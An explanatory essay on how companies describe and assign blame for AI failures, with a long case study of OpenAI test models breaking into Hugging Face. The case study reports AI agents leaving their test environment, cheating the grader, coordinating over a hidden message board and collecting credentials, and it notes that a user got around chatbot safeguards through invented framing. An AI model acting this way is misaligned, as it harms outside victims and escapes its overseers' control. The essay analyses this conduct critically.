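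The low share of denials also does not mean that companies usually admit fault. Silence and delay rarely produce an article, so Popchanovska and colleagues expect their figure to be an underestimate. The method also uses only one article per entry, which for the AI Incident Database is the first report linked to the incident, so it would usually miss a denial or admission made a month later. The larger total for investigations is prone to overcounting, because an announced investigation counts as much as a completed one. Even a spokesperson's statement that the company is "looking into it" may have been counted.

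### What companies tell their investors

Reports to investors are a harder test, because American law regulates their contents. A listed company files an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and notices of major events (Form 8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The annual report must describe the most significant risks to the business, and false or incomplete disclosures can lead to enforcement, lawsuits or criminal charges. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites an average of 13 pages about risk in recent filings by Fortune 500 companies, which is enough space to mention a failure.

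Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for disclosures of AI incidents in company filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could match 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and coded the most specific disclosure they found.

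| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself, identifiable from the details | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies do write about AI risk, but in general terms that often didn't match the incident. Their language covered both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot had defamed somebody might warn about faulty chatbots in general without mentioning defamation.

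The few failures that appeared in the filings had usually cost money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment after it suspended its Cruise self-driving cars. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, and neither did any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

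Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident's absence from the filings is not evidence of wrongdoing. Disclosure under securities law depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, and no general American rule required companies to report AI incidents. One chatbot error is trivial to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet. The pattern of cases fits this explanation. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon account for 254 of the incidents but only three of the seven disclosures. The other 16 companies had 53 incidents and four disclosures, all by General Motors or Zillow. Companies may also have discussed an incident in a press release, blog post or investor call, which the search covered only if it formed part of a filing.

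The exact number of disclosures is also uncertain. A second coder disagreed with all three "legal consequence" codes, so the true total could be from five to seven. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed to have no disclosure, and found no missed disclosures. With a sample of that size, the miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Across 300 incidents, that would mean around 20 missed disclosures, nearly three times as many as they found, though specific disclosure would still be rare.

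### Statements and learning

These studies are good evidence of what companies say in public but much weaker evidence of whether companies learn, even where a company has published an official response. Microsoft titled its 2016 blog post about Tay *Learning from Tay's introduction*. In the same year, a security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and the company operating it issued its first "Field Incident Report". In 2024, Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical images and promised a fix. Richards and colleagues found that these responses all expressed an intention to learn and improve, but none explained what the company was learning or what it would do differently.

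In the AI Incident Database, a statement qualifies as a response if it directly acknowledges the incident. It does not have to explain the causes or how a recurrence will be prevented. The database's own worked example is a report by Facebook on how an operation called The BL had used its services to manipulate people. Facebook described the incident and its immediate remedies in detail, but not how it would prevent a recurrence.

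Companies may also learn from failures without saying so publicly. Popchanovska and colleagues note that engineers often record their fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring in documents that outsiders don't see, while lawsuits and fines become news. A dataset built from press reports will therefore miss some companies that fixed the cause without announcing it, and include some that announced a fix they never made.

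The dental software company from the earlier example would be difficult to classify. If no journalist heard about the deleted records, the incident would not appear in any of these studies. If a local newspaper printed the company's statement, Richards and colleagues would probably class it as an indirect acknowledgement that blamed a user. Popchanovska's model would record that the company had restored the files, and might or might not classify the remark about the receptionist as defensive. Chincholikar and Chawla would look for the incident only if the company were publicly listed. These classifications would be the same whether or not the managers had gone back to the engineer's proposal and added the confirmation step.

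## Who or what gets the blame?

The dental software company blamed the receptionist when it mentioned "an ambiguous request from a user". An organisation can also blame the person who approved a decision, an employee, a supplier or the AI system itself. In 2025, for example, the AI company xAI attributed unprompted political answers from its chatbot Grok to an "unauthorized modification". Whoever or whatever is blamed has usually contributed to the harm, and the argument is about how much.

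### The user

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025).

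In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event" (quoted in Futurism), the harm was due in whole or in part to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in TechSpot). OpenAI also pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm.

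Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answer also claimed Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also claimed that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, who had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

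Some of this is less damning than it sounds. American defendants usually plead every defence they might need, because they can lose the ones they leave out, so a list of five kinds of misuse is partly a legal precaution. Adam's history is also relevant, because suicide seldom has a single cause and a court could hardly judge ChatGPT's part in his death without knowing about the other causes.

The argument from the terms of service is much weaker. A rule against discussing suicide doesn't settle what ChatGPT should do when a 16-year-old breaks it, and a company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some will. OpenAI also argued that Adam got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as inventing a character. But if a teenager can get around a safeguard, that is also evidence of how well the safeguard works. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT offered help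 many times, but also that the conversations continued after each offer. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but nobody acted on them, and that the company had earlier removed a safeguard that ended such conversations.

The two sides have different evidence. Adam's parents found his chats on his phone and could quote from them. OpenAI objected that the quotes were selective and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expresses its "deepest sympathies" and says that its response to the suit includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". A December update adds that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Adam's conduct is unusually well documented as a result. To document OpenAI's conduct equally well, the family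 would need the company's internal records, including what its tests had found and what its staff did about flagged messages. Until such records are disclosed, an account that concentrates on the user will look better supported than it is.

After the suit, OpenAI added parental controls, with alerts when a teenager may be in distress, and according to TechSpot it stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asked the public to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged in court. This is good advice, but OpenAI had already concluded in its filing that ChatGPT was not the cause.

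No verdict has settled the matter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had combined 13 cases to be handled together, and the Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists Raine among them. By August 2026 another judge had appointed lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that more families were still suing in October and that their lawyers expected the new cases to join the same proceeding.

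### The human who nominally decides

A company can also deny that its AI made any decisions. In 2023 the families of deceased patients brought a class action against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. The families allege that nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew it had a 90 percent error rate but kept using it because fewer than 1 percent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions.

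The 90 percent figure in the families' complaint is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If UnitedHealth issued 10,000 denials, fewer than 100 patients would have appealed and about 90 percent of them would have won, while nobody would have re-examined the more than 9,900 other denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90 percent. It could also still be alarmingly high, and we can't work out the rate from the appeals alone.

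UnitedHealth's defence could be literally true and still misleading, because reviewers may get into trouble for ignoring a guide. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted, and that employees who strayed from it risked discipline. If that is right, the reviewers' signatures are weak evidence that they made the decisions. How often they overrode the prediction, and what happened to them when they did, would be better evidence.

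Killoran and Park ask whether the engineers, the company, the case managers or the AI system was to blame. In its statement, UnitedHealth places its reviewers between the algorithm and the patient, so that any wrong denial becomes an individual reviewer's judgement, though UnitedHealth does not accuse them of anything. Whether people or the algorithm made the decisions also matters in court. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Killoran and Park describe the case as ongoing.

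In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such employees to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a system that he or she could barely control, which protects the technology and its maker.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. But automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment. A more recent example is the safety driver who faced criminal charges after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. UnitedHealth's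 reviewers fit the idea less well, because the families are suing the company and not its staff.

An experiment gives Elish's idea some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical cases where a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. Most real failures of supervised AI involve two errors, because the system makes a mistake and the supervisor fails to catch it. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore react too mildly to faulty automation.

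### The machine that "went rogue"

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of the coverage described the models as having gone rogue. NPR used the phrase in its headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, but the story quotes milder language from OpenAI. The company called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". It also disclosed that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI's account therefore included a human decision, although it attributed most of the actions to the models.

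"Rogue" usually describes an elephant that has left its herd or a trader who has ignored the bank's rules. Applied to an AI model, the word suggests that the model had its own aims and abandoned its assignment, while its owner was more or less a bystander. Critics reject all of this. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards" and that describing the model as rogue spares the company some criticism.

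Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, was more specific in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. He said people had designed a test that measured success only by whether the models achieved an objective, deliberately relaxed some of the normal security controls, and underestimated what the models might do. He compared this to asking a dog to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. If the dog heads for a ball in the park, its owner has misjudged how literally it would take the task. He also said that AI companies benefit from announcements that make their models look extraordinarily capable, so readers should separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

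The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further and blames OpenAI's "sloppiness". He points out that the test existed to measure how well AI systems can attack other systems, so an attack should not have surprised anybody. He also cites Financial Times reporting that early tests had prompted warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident", and that employees were "unsurprised" when one happened. If the reporting is accurate, this is the most damaging evidence against the rogue account, because a company can hardly present a failure as the machine's own initiative if its staff had predicted it.

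But the critics sometimes go too far. Cools said the system "followed specific instructions". OpenAI had told the models to attack computer systems, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told NPR that the models did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell", and called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. One of Newport's readers objected that a capable AI that narrowly pursues a goal and causes serious damage along the way is a textbook case of misalignment, and that it can be extremely dangerous without malicious intent.

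Most of this disagreement is over whether to ask why the models had the opportunity to attack another company or why they took it. OpenAI's decisions explain the opportunity, and the way the models had learned to pursue goals explains why they took it. "Rogue" is a fair description of conduct that nobody had authorised, but it is misleading about motive, since the models were still working on the task they had been set. The explanation a company accepts also affects what it fixes. If it accepted only that it had been careless, it would build a stronger test environment but might never ask what in its training had produced such behaviour. Blaming only rogue models might lead it to retrain them while leaving the same managers free to approve the next test on the same terms.

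It isn't clear that the phrase protects OpenAI, because a prosecutor has reason to ask why a company was running a machine it couldn't control. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits also raise concerns about "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa added a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents.

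### A school strike and the wrong machine

The public can also blame a machine without an organisation suggesting it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile destroyed a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 165 people, most of them children. Within days, people online said that Anthropic's AI model Claude had selected the target.

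Memorandum's *When The Machine Takes The Fall* recounts the Guardian's reporting, which gave a different explanation. The target file described the site as a military facility because it relied on a database at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to a military compound, but it had become a school years earlier and nobody had updated the entry. Nobody ran a basic search, which would have exposed the mistake because the school had a public website and appeared on widely available maps.

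This corrects the record about Claude, but it would be a pity if the search for causes now stopped at "an outdated database". The process was reportedly handling nearly 1,000 decisions an hour, or about one every 3.6 seconds. No analyst can look up a building at that speed, which explains why nobody noticed that the old entry had made the file wrong. Someone chose that pace, with or without the help of AI, and that decision is also one of the causes. Blaming Claude diverted attention from it, and blaming a clerk who failed to update a record could do the same.

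### How people judge a machine's mistakes

Organisations might have good reason to blame a machine rather than a person. *When Algorithms Fail* (Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers respond when a brand causes harm. Participants judged the brand less harshly when they were told that the harm came from an algorithm's error rather than a person's. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi tested the explanation that people see less of a mind in an algorithm. On this account, people think an algorithm is less able to plan and act, so they hold it less responsible for the harm, and some of this leniency extends to the brand.

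For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies, mostly about companies whose hiring favoured men, with participants who included technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they were less likely to think it had a prejudiced motive. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. A rejected applicant loses the same job either way, and a biased algorithm can reject many more applicants than one biased manager.

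Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found limits to this leniency. People responded more negatively to an algorithm's error if the algorithm had human features, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. A modern chatbot meets all of these conditions, so the experiments suggest that an AI company would get less leniency for a chatbot's error than a bank would for a faulty spreadsheet. They also suggest that saying an AI "went rogue" is poor public relations, because it attributes to the machine the kind of mind that makes people less forgiving.

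The researchers also found that, after an algorithm's error, consumers responded better to news that other technology would supervise the algorithm than to news that people would. A company guided by these responses would advertise supervision by technology even if human supervision prevented more errors.

In all these experiments, participants were told what had caused the harm. In a real case, the parties often dispute the cause, and people may not believe a company that blames its algorithm. The studies show how people judge a machine's error once they accept that the machine made it, but not whether they will accept that explanation in the first place.

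Describing a machine as a person may also affect how carefully people check its work before anything fails. Memorandum summarises research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which people caught 18 percent fewer errors in identical work when they believed it came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. They were also 44 percent more likely to pass questionable work to a manager than to trust their own corrections. Passing it on is sometimes right, but the missed errors are harder to excuse. In Wiles's survey of managers, 23 percent said their organisations listed AI agents on the organisation chart, which lets staff blame an agent that cannot be disciplined.

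### When is it fair to blame somebody else?

Users, operators and suppliers do sometimes cause harm, so a company that always accepted all the blame would also be giving a false account. OpenAI faces another suit, from a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The main responsibility for a shooting lies with the shooter, but whether OpenAI could have known is a question of fact that the chat logs and the company's internal alerts should help to answer.

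American product liability law has long experience with such disputes. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists the design choices that this law already evaluates: warnings, defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. Foreseeable misuse is the most useful of these ideas for judging a company that blames its users. A chair manufacturer, for example, should expect people to stand on its chairs and make them strong enough. In the same guide, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) describe how plaintiffs build a case against an AI company by arguing that it knew or should have known that users would rely on the system's answers, and that it could have designed the system to slow down, qualify its advice or escalate. This is a lawyer's argument and can also be unfair, because almost any accident looks preventable afterwards, but it at least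 has to rest on documents.

Four kinds of evidence are most useful for distinguishing fair attribution from blame-shifting. The first is what the organisation knew beforehand. The rejected proposal for a confirmation step would discredit the dental software company's case against the receptionist, and the reported warnings at OpenAI likewise discredit the idea that its models' behaviour was unexpected.

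Whether blame is fair also depends on whether the person had the information, time and authority to act differently. It is fair to blame a reviewer for approving an obvious mistake if he or she had ten minutes to read the file and could overrule the algorithm without penalty, but not if he or she had only four seconds or had to meet a target of 1 percent.

It also helps to know what other people did in the same position. If 5,000 receptionists had used the dental agent for a year and only one had given an instruction this vague, blaming the user would be fairly persuasive. If one instruction in fifty was that vague, the company was relying on luck. Usually only the company can count these instructions, so a company that blames a user should publish the count.

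The last is what the organisation repairs. A supplier that caused a failure should face new terms, tests or replacement, while a user whose conduct really was bizarre may call for no change. If a company blames a user and then redesigns the product, it evidently thinks the design could have been better. That does not show that the design caused the failure, because a decent company will also make improvements after a tragedy it did not cause, and outsiders should not punish it for doing so. It is more telling when a company blames a user and leaves the next one able to do the same damage.

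## How did the account of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident change?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's first public account stressed how determined the models had been to pass their test and how well the two companies were working together. Five weeks later, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", traced the models' behaviour partly to the way it had trained them, and admitted that it should have acted sooner in response to earlier signs. Nearly every change made the account more accurate and less flattering to OpenAI. But the company has still not explained why staff who had seen some of those signs let the tests continue.

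### The accounts in order

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys). Hugging Face had closed the flaws, called in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI had attacked it. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model that had none. Both guesses were wrong, as a leading developer had reduced the safeguards on its own models for a test. The mistake was easy to correct because Hugging Face had clearly labelled this point as unknown.

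OpenAI also did not know at first that its own models had breached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had left behind, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them, and this was how OpenAI learned that its models were responsible. This is Willison's (2026) favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

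OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and added dated updates on 28 and 29 July. By then it was under pressure to explain more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July. The next day, the company promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face then published a technical timeline, which filled 23 pages when Forlini (2026) printed it out. The comparison in Forlini's title, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, is a little unfair, since Hugging Face had been investigating for about two weeks and OpenAI for eight days.

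OpenAI gave a fuller presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August and released its long report three weeks later. The table compares the main accounts.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 28–29 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An AI agent system of unknown origin used flaws in data processing | OpenAI models, with safeguards reduced for a test, were "hyperfocused" on solving it | The more capable of the two named models was an internal prototype, never meant for release | Training had rewarded similar behaviour, some test tasks may have been impossible, monitoring did not cover the test, and OpenAI responded weakly to early signs |
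| Scale | Some internal datasets and credentials; more than 17,000 recorded actions | The models went after test solutions in Hugging Face's database; no figures | OpenAI had found nothing else as severe | 41 Hugging Face servers and four private code repositories; also 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems |
| Detection | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally; Hugging Face had already stopped it | Nothing new | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended; a team had seen signs in late May |
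| Other victims | Hugging Face was still checking partners and customers | None mentioned | Four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests | A customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of an unnamed service, among others |
| Lessons | Have a capable AI model ready on your own machines before an attack | Safety must keep pace with capability; defenders should use advanced models | Outside reviewers would inform the full report | Stronger isolation, monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training, clear rules on who can stop a test |

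Some statements in the July accounts were accurate but easy to misread. On 21 July, OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had actually noticed later activity in OpenAI's own systems. After the full report came out, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

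OpenAI opened its update of 28 July by reassuring readers that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in the break-in. This was true, but one of the models that did take part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. OpenAI had named it in the original post, and the version under test had fewer safeguards than the one customers used, so this was hardly concealment. Still, a customer who read only the update could easily have concluded that no OpenAI product had been involved.

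### What the first post stressed

In its headline on 21 July, OpenAI announced that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address" a security incident "during model evaluation". This wording presented the companies as partners and left out the break-in, the origin of the problem, and whose model and evaluation were involved. OpenAI did take responsibility in the second sentence of the text, where anyone who read past the headline would soon have seen it.

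CNBC and ABC7 wrote their own headlines, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, and both made it clear that OpenAI's technology had hacked another company. Other coverage read as if its writers had seen only the disclosure's headline. In the trade press, *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) led with the two companies investigating together. Bournemouth University's *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, a notice from a computer security team, kept the headline word for word and presented the disclosure as the result of a joint investigation. The news site NeuronFeed wrongly reported that the breach had happened during joint evaluation work by the two companies. The headline is easy to misread in this way, though a few examples can't show how many readers were misled.

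The two companies did cooperate. Hugging Face's findings helped OpenAI confirm that both were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical timeline. In Benoit's terms, some of this was corrective action as well as bolstering. The fault in the cooperation narrative was that OpenAI's headline featured the joint clean-up instead of the break-in.

The post ended with a quotation from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who was "grateful for the collaboration". Thanks from a victim help a company in trouble, since readers may take them as forgiveness. Here they are weak evidence of it, partly because OpenAI was one of Hugging Face's customers. Delangue also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, an implied criticism of OpenAI, which had just found its secret research model in another company's servers. Four days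 later he called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. After meeting OpenAI's executives, he asked the company to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

One day after connecting its models to the attack, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" pointed to the models being "hyperfocused" on solving the test. That was a strong conclusion to reach so soon, even in findings that OpenAI called preliminary. The word "hyperfocused", which can be a compliment, also made the break-in look like an excess of diligence.

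OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the August report, contradicted part of this conclusion. It reported that most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, and that they continued because they had wrongly inferred that the grading software would also check how they had got it. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access that might be useful to the group. "Hyperfocused" was therefore a fair description of the models' persistence but not of what they were doing. The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day still gives the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online, so the two documents explain the motive differently.

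In the first post, OpenAI also addressed "defenders", the people who protect computer systems, at length. It said it was sharing its findings to help them, included a chart of how well its models performed in long cyber operations, and encouraged them to apply for access to those models. In effect, OpenAI was recommending its product while explaining how that product had broken into a business. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that the post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

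OpenAI's offer to give defenders better access responded to a problem that Hugging Face had raised. On 16 July, Hugging Face complained that commercial AI models had refused to help it analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. But the offer did not need to be in the first account of the failure, and it took up room that OpenAI could have used to say when it had first noticed anything wrong.

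### The "warning shot"

By August, OpenAI had shifted from explaining what its models could do to explaining why they had acted as they did. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published in September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". It now blamed misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks by methods their developers neither intended nor wanted. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* likewise treated the August report as an admission that alignment had failed as much as security.

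This is a change of frame in Entman's sense. The new diagnosis required a new remedy, in which OpenAI would change how it trained its models as well as patching software.

OpenAI's evidence for the wider explanation is fairly good. Its staff reviewed training records and found cases where a model had earned a reward after getting around the limits of its environment. Such rewards make a model more likely to do the same again, and this behaviour became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model. The test itself made matters worse, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93 percent came from those 198. The company had given its models an enormous amount of time to work on the tasks, and they rarely gave up.

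The phrase "warning shot" is more alarming than "hyperfocused", but it still slightly understates the incident, because a warning shot is meant to miss and this attack breached Hugging Face. OpenAI said the warning was for itself "and for the world", in line with its July prediction that such incidents would become more common. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

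A company that draws a lesson for the whole industry from its own failure can easily overlook what it should learn itself. The July post had this weakness, since its "primary lesson" was that safety must keep pace with capability, which applies to every AI developer and doesn't identify any mistake by OpenAI. In the August post, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and said the causes included weaknesses in its own response to early signs.

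OpenAI's August documents sometimes differ in how much blame the company accepted. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a fault rather than just a missed opportunity. Forlini and Axios both quoted the milder "could have" wording.

The technical report also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other models. Resodihardjo's review of blame research would predict that calling the crisis a one-off draws attention away from senior people. The description also fits badly with the rest of the report. OpenAI's charts show the relevant behaviour increasing during training, and in late May agents in an unrelated exercise had already used strangers' exposed credentials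 on Hugging Face's site. The damage in July was exceptional, but the conduct that led to it had been building up for at least two months.

### Before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents that were supposed to work separately exchanging messages through a shared internal service for supplying software. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

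Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that an unauthorised user had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, and on 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

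As ordinary computer security, the response was quick and competent. The responders found a security hole, closed it and told the people who could close it for everyone else. But the response was also a clear example of single-loop learning. The responders restored the service so that the tests could continue, which they did with the same models, the same impossible tasks and no monitoring of the models' reasoning.

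OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the agents' message board, or appreciate what the messages meant, when they dealt with the incident of 5 July. If so, the failure was one of communication, because the people making decisions in July did not know what another team had observed in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May", but a company's knowledge is useful only if it reaches the people who have to act on it.

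Early closure is the less comfortable explanation. On this view, the responders had enough material to ask what the agents were trying to do, but stopped at "a flaw in the software" because that was already a satisfactory answer. It was correct, since the flaw was real and they had fixed it. But by 5 July they had also found an unauthorised user, unauthorised storage areas and changes to the settings, which together suggest sustained and purposeful activity. They had the copy of the storage too, which presumably contained the agents' messages.

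The alert of 27 June is evidence against the idea that the information never arrived. The technical report states that responders linked the activity to a test that was using the service "as an improvised message board". Axios takes this to mean that the responders had discovered the message board themselves. If so, some of OpenAI's response staff knew about it eight days before the incident of 5 July, and any failure to pass the knowledge on happened between them and their leaders. But the responders may have seen only suspicious traffic from a test, and whoever wrote that sentence in August may have described the alert using what OpenAI had learned since.

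The shorter August post doesn't mention the 27 June alert. It goes straight from the team's observation in late May to the incident of 5 July, so someone who read only the post would think that nobody outside that team, including the response staff, had known about the observation. The technical report, which far fewer people will have read, makes that much harder to believe.

The on-call staff may have let the test continue because a test of hacking ability is bound to set off alarms meant for hackers. The test would have been a true explanation of the alert, which would have given an engineer a reason to stop looking. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. But if the staff did know about the message board, this is the closest thing we have to a trial of the communication theory, and the result counts against it, since they had the missing fact and did not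 stop the test.

The most likely explanation combines early closure on 27 June with some ignorance among the leaders on 5 July. OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this, especially the ticket for the June alert. It should show whether the responders mentioned the message board, who received the ticket and why the responders thought it safe to continue. If the leaders received a ticket that described the board, that would seriously undermine OpenAI's explanation.

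It also matters how the responders recorded the July incident. If they listed the agents' purpose as an open question, whoever restarted the tests accepted a known risk, but if they marked the cause as found, they closed the case early. It would also help to know whether anybody looked up earlier alerts about the same service or opened the preserved copy before 7 July, and what the person who approved the restart had heard.

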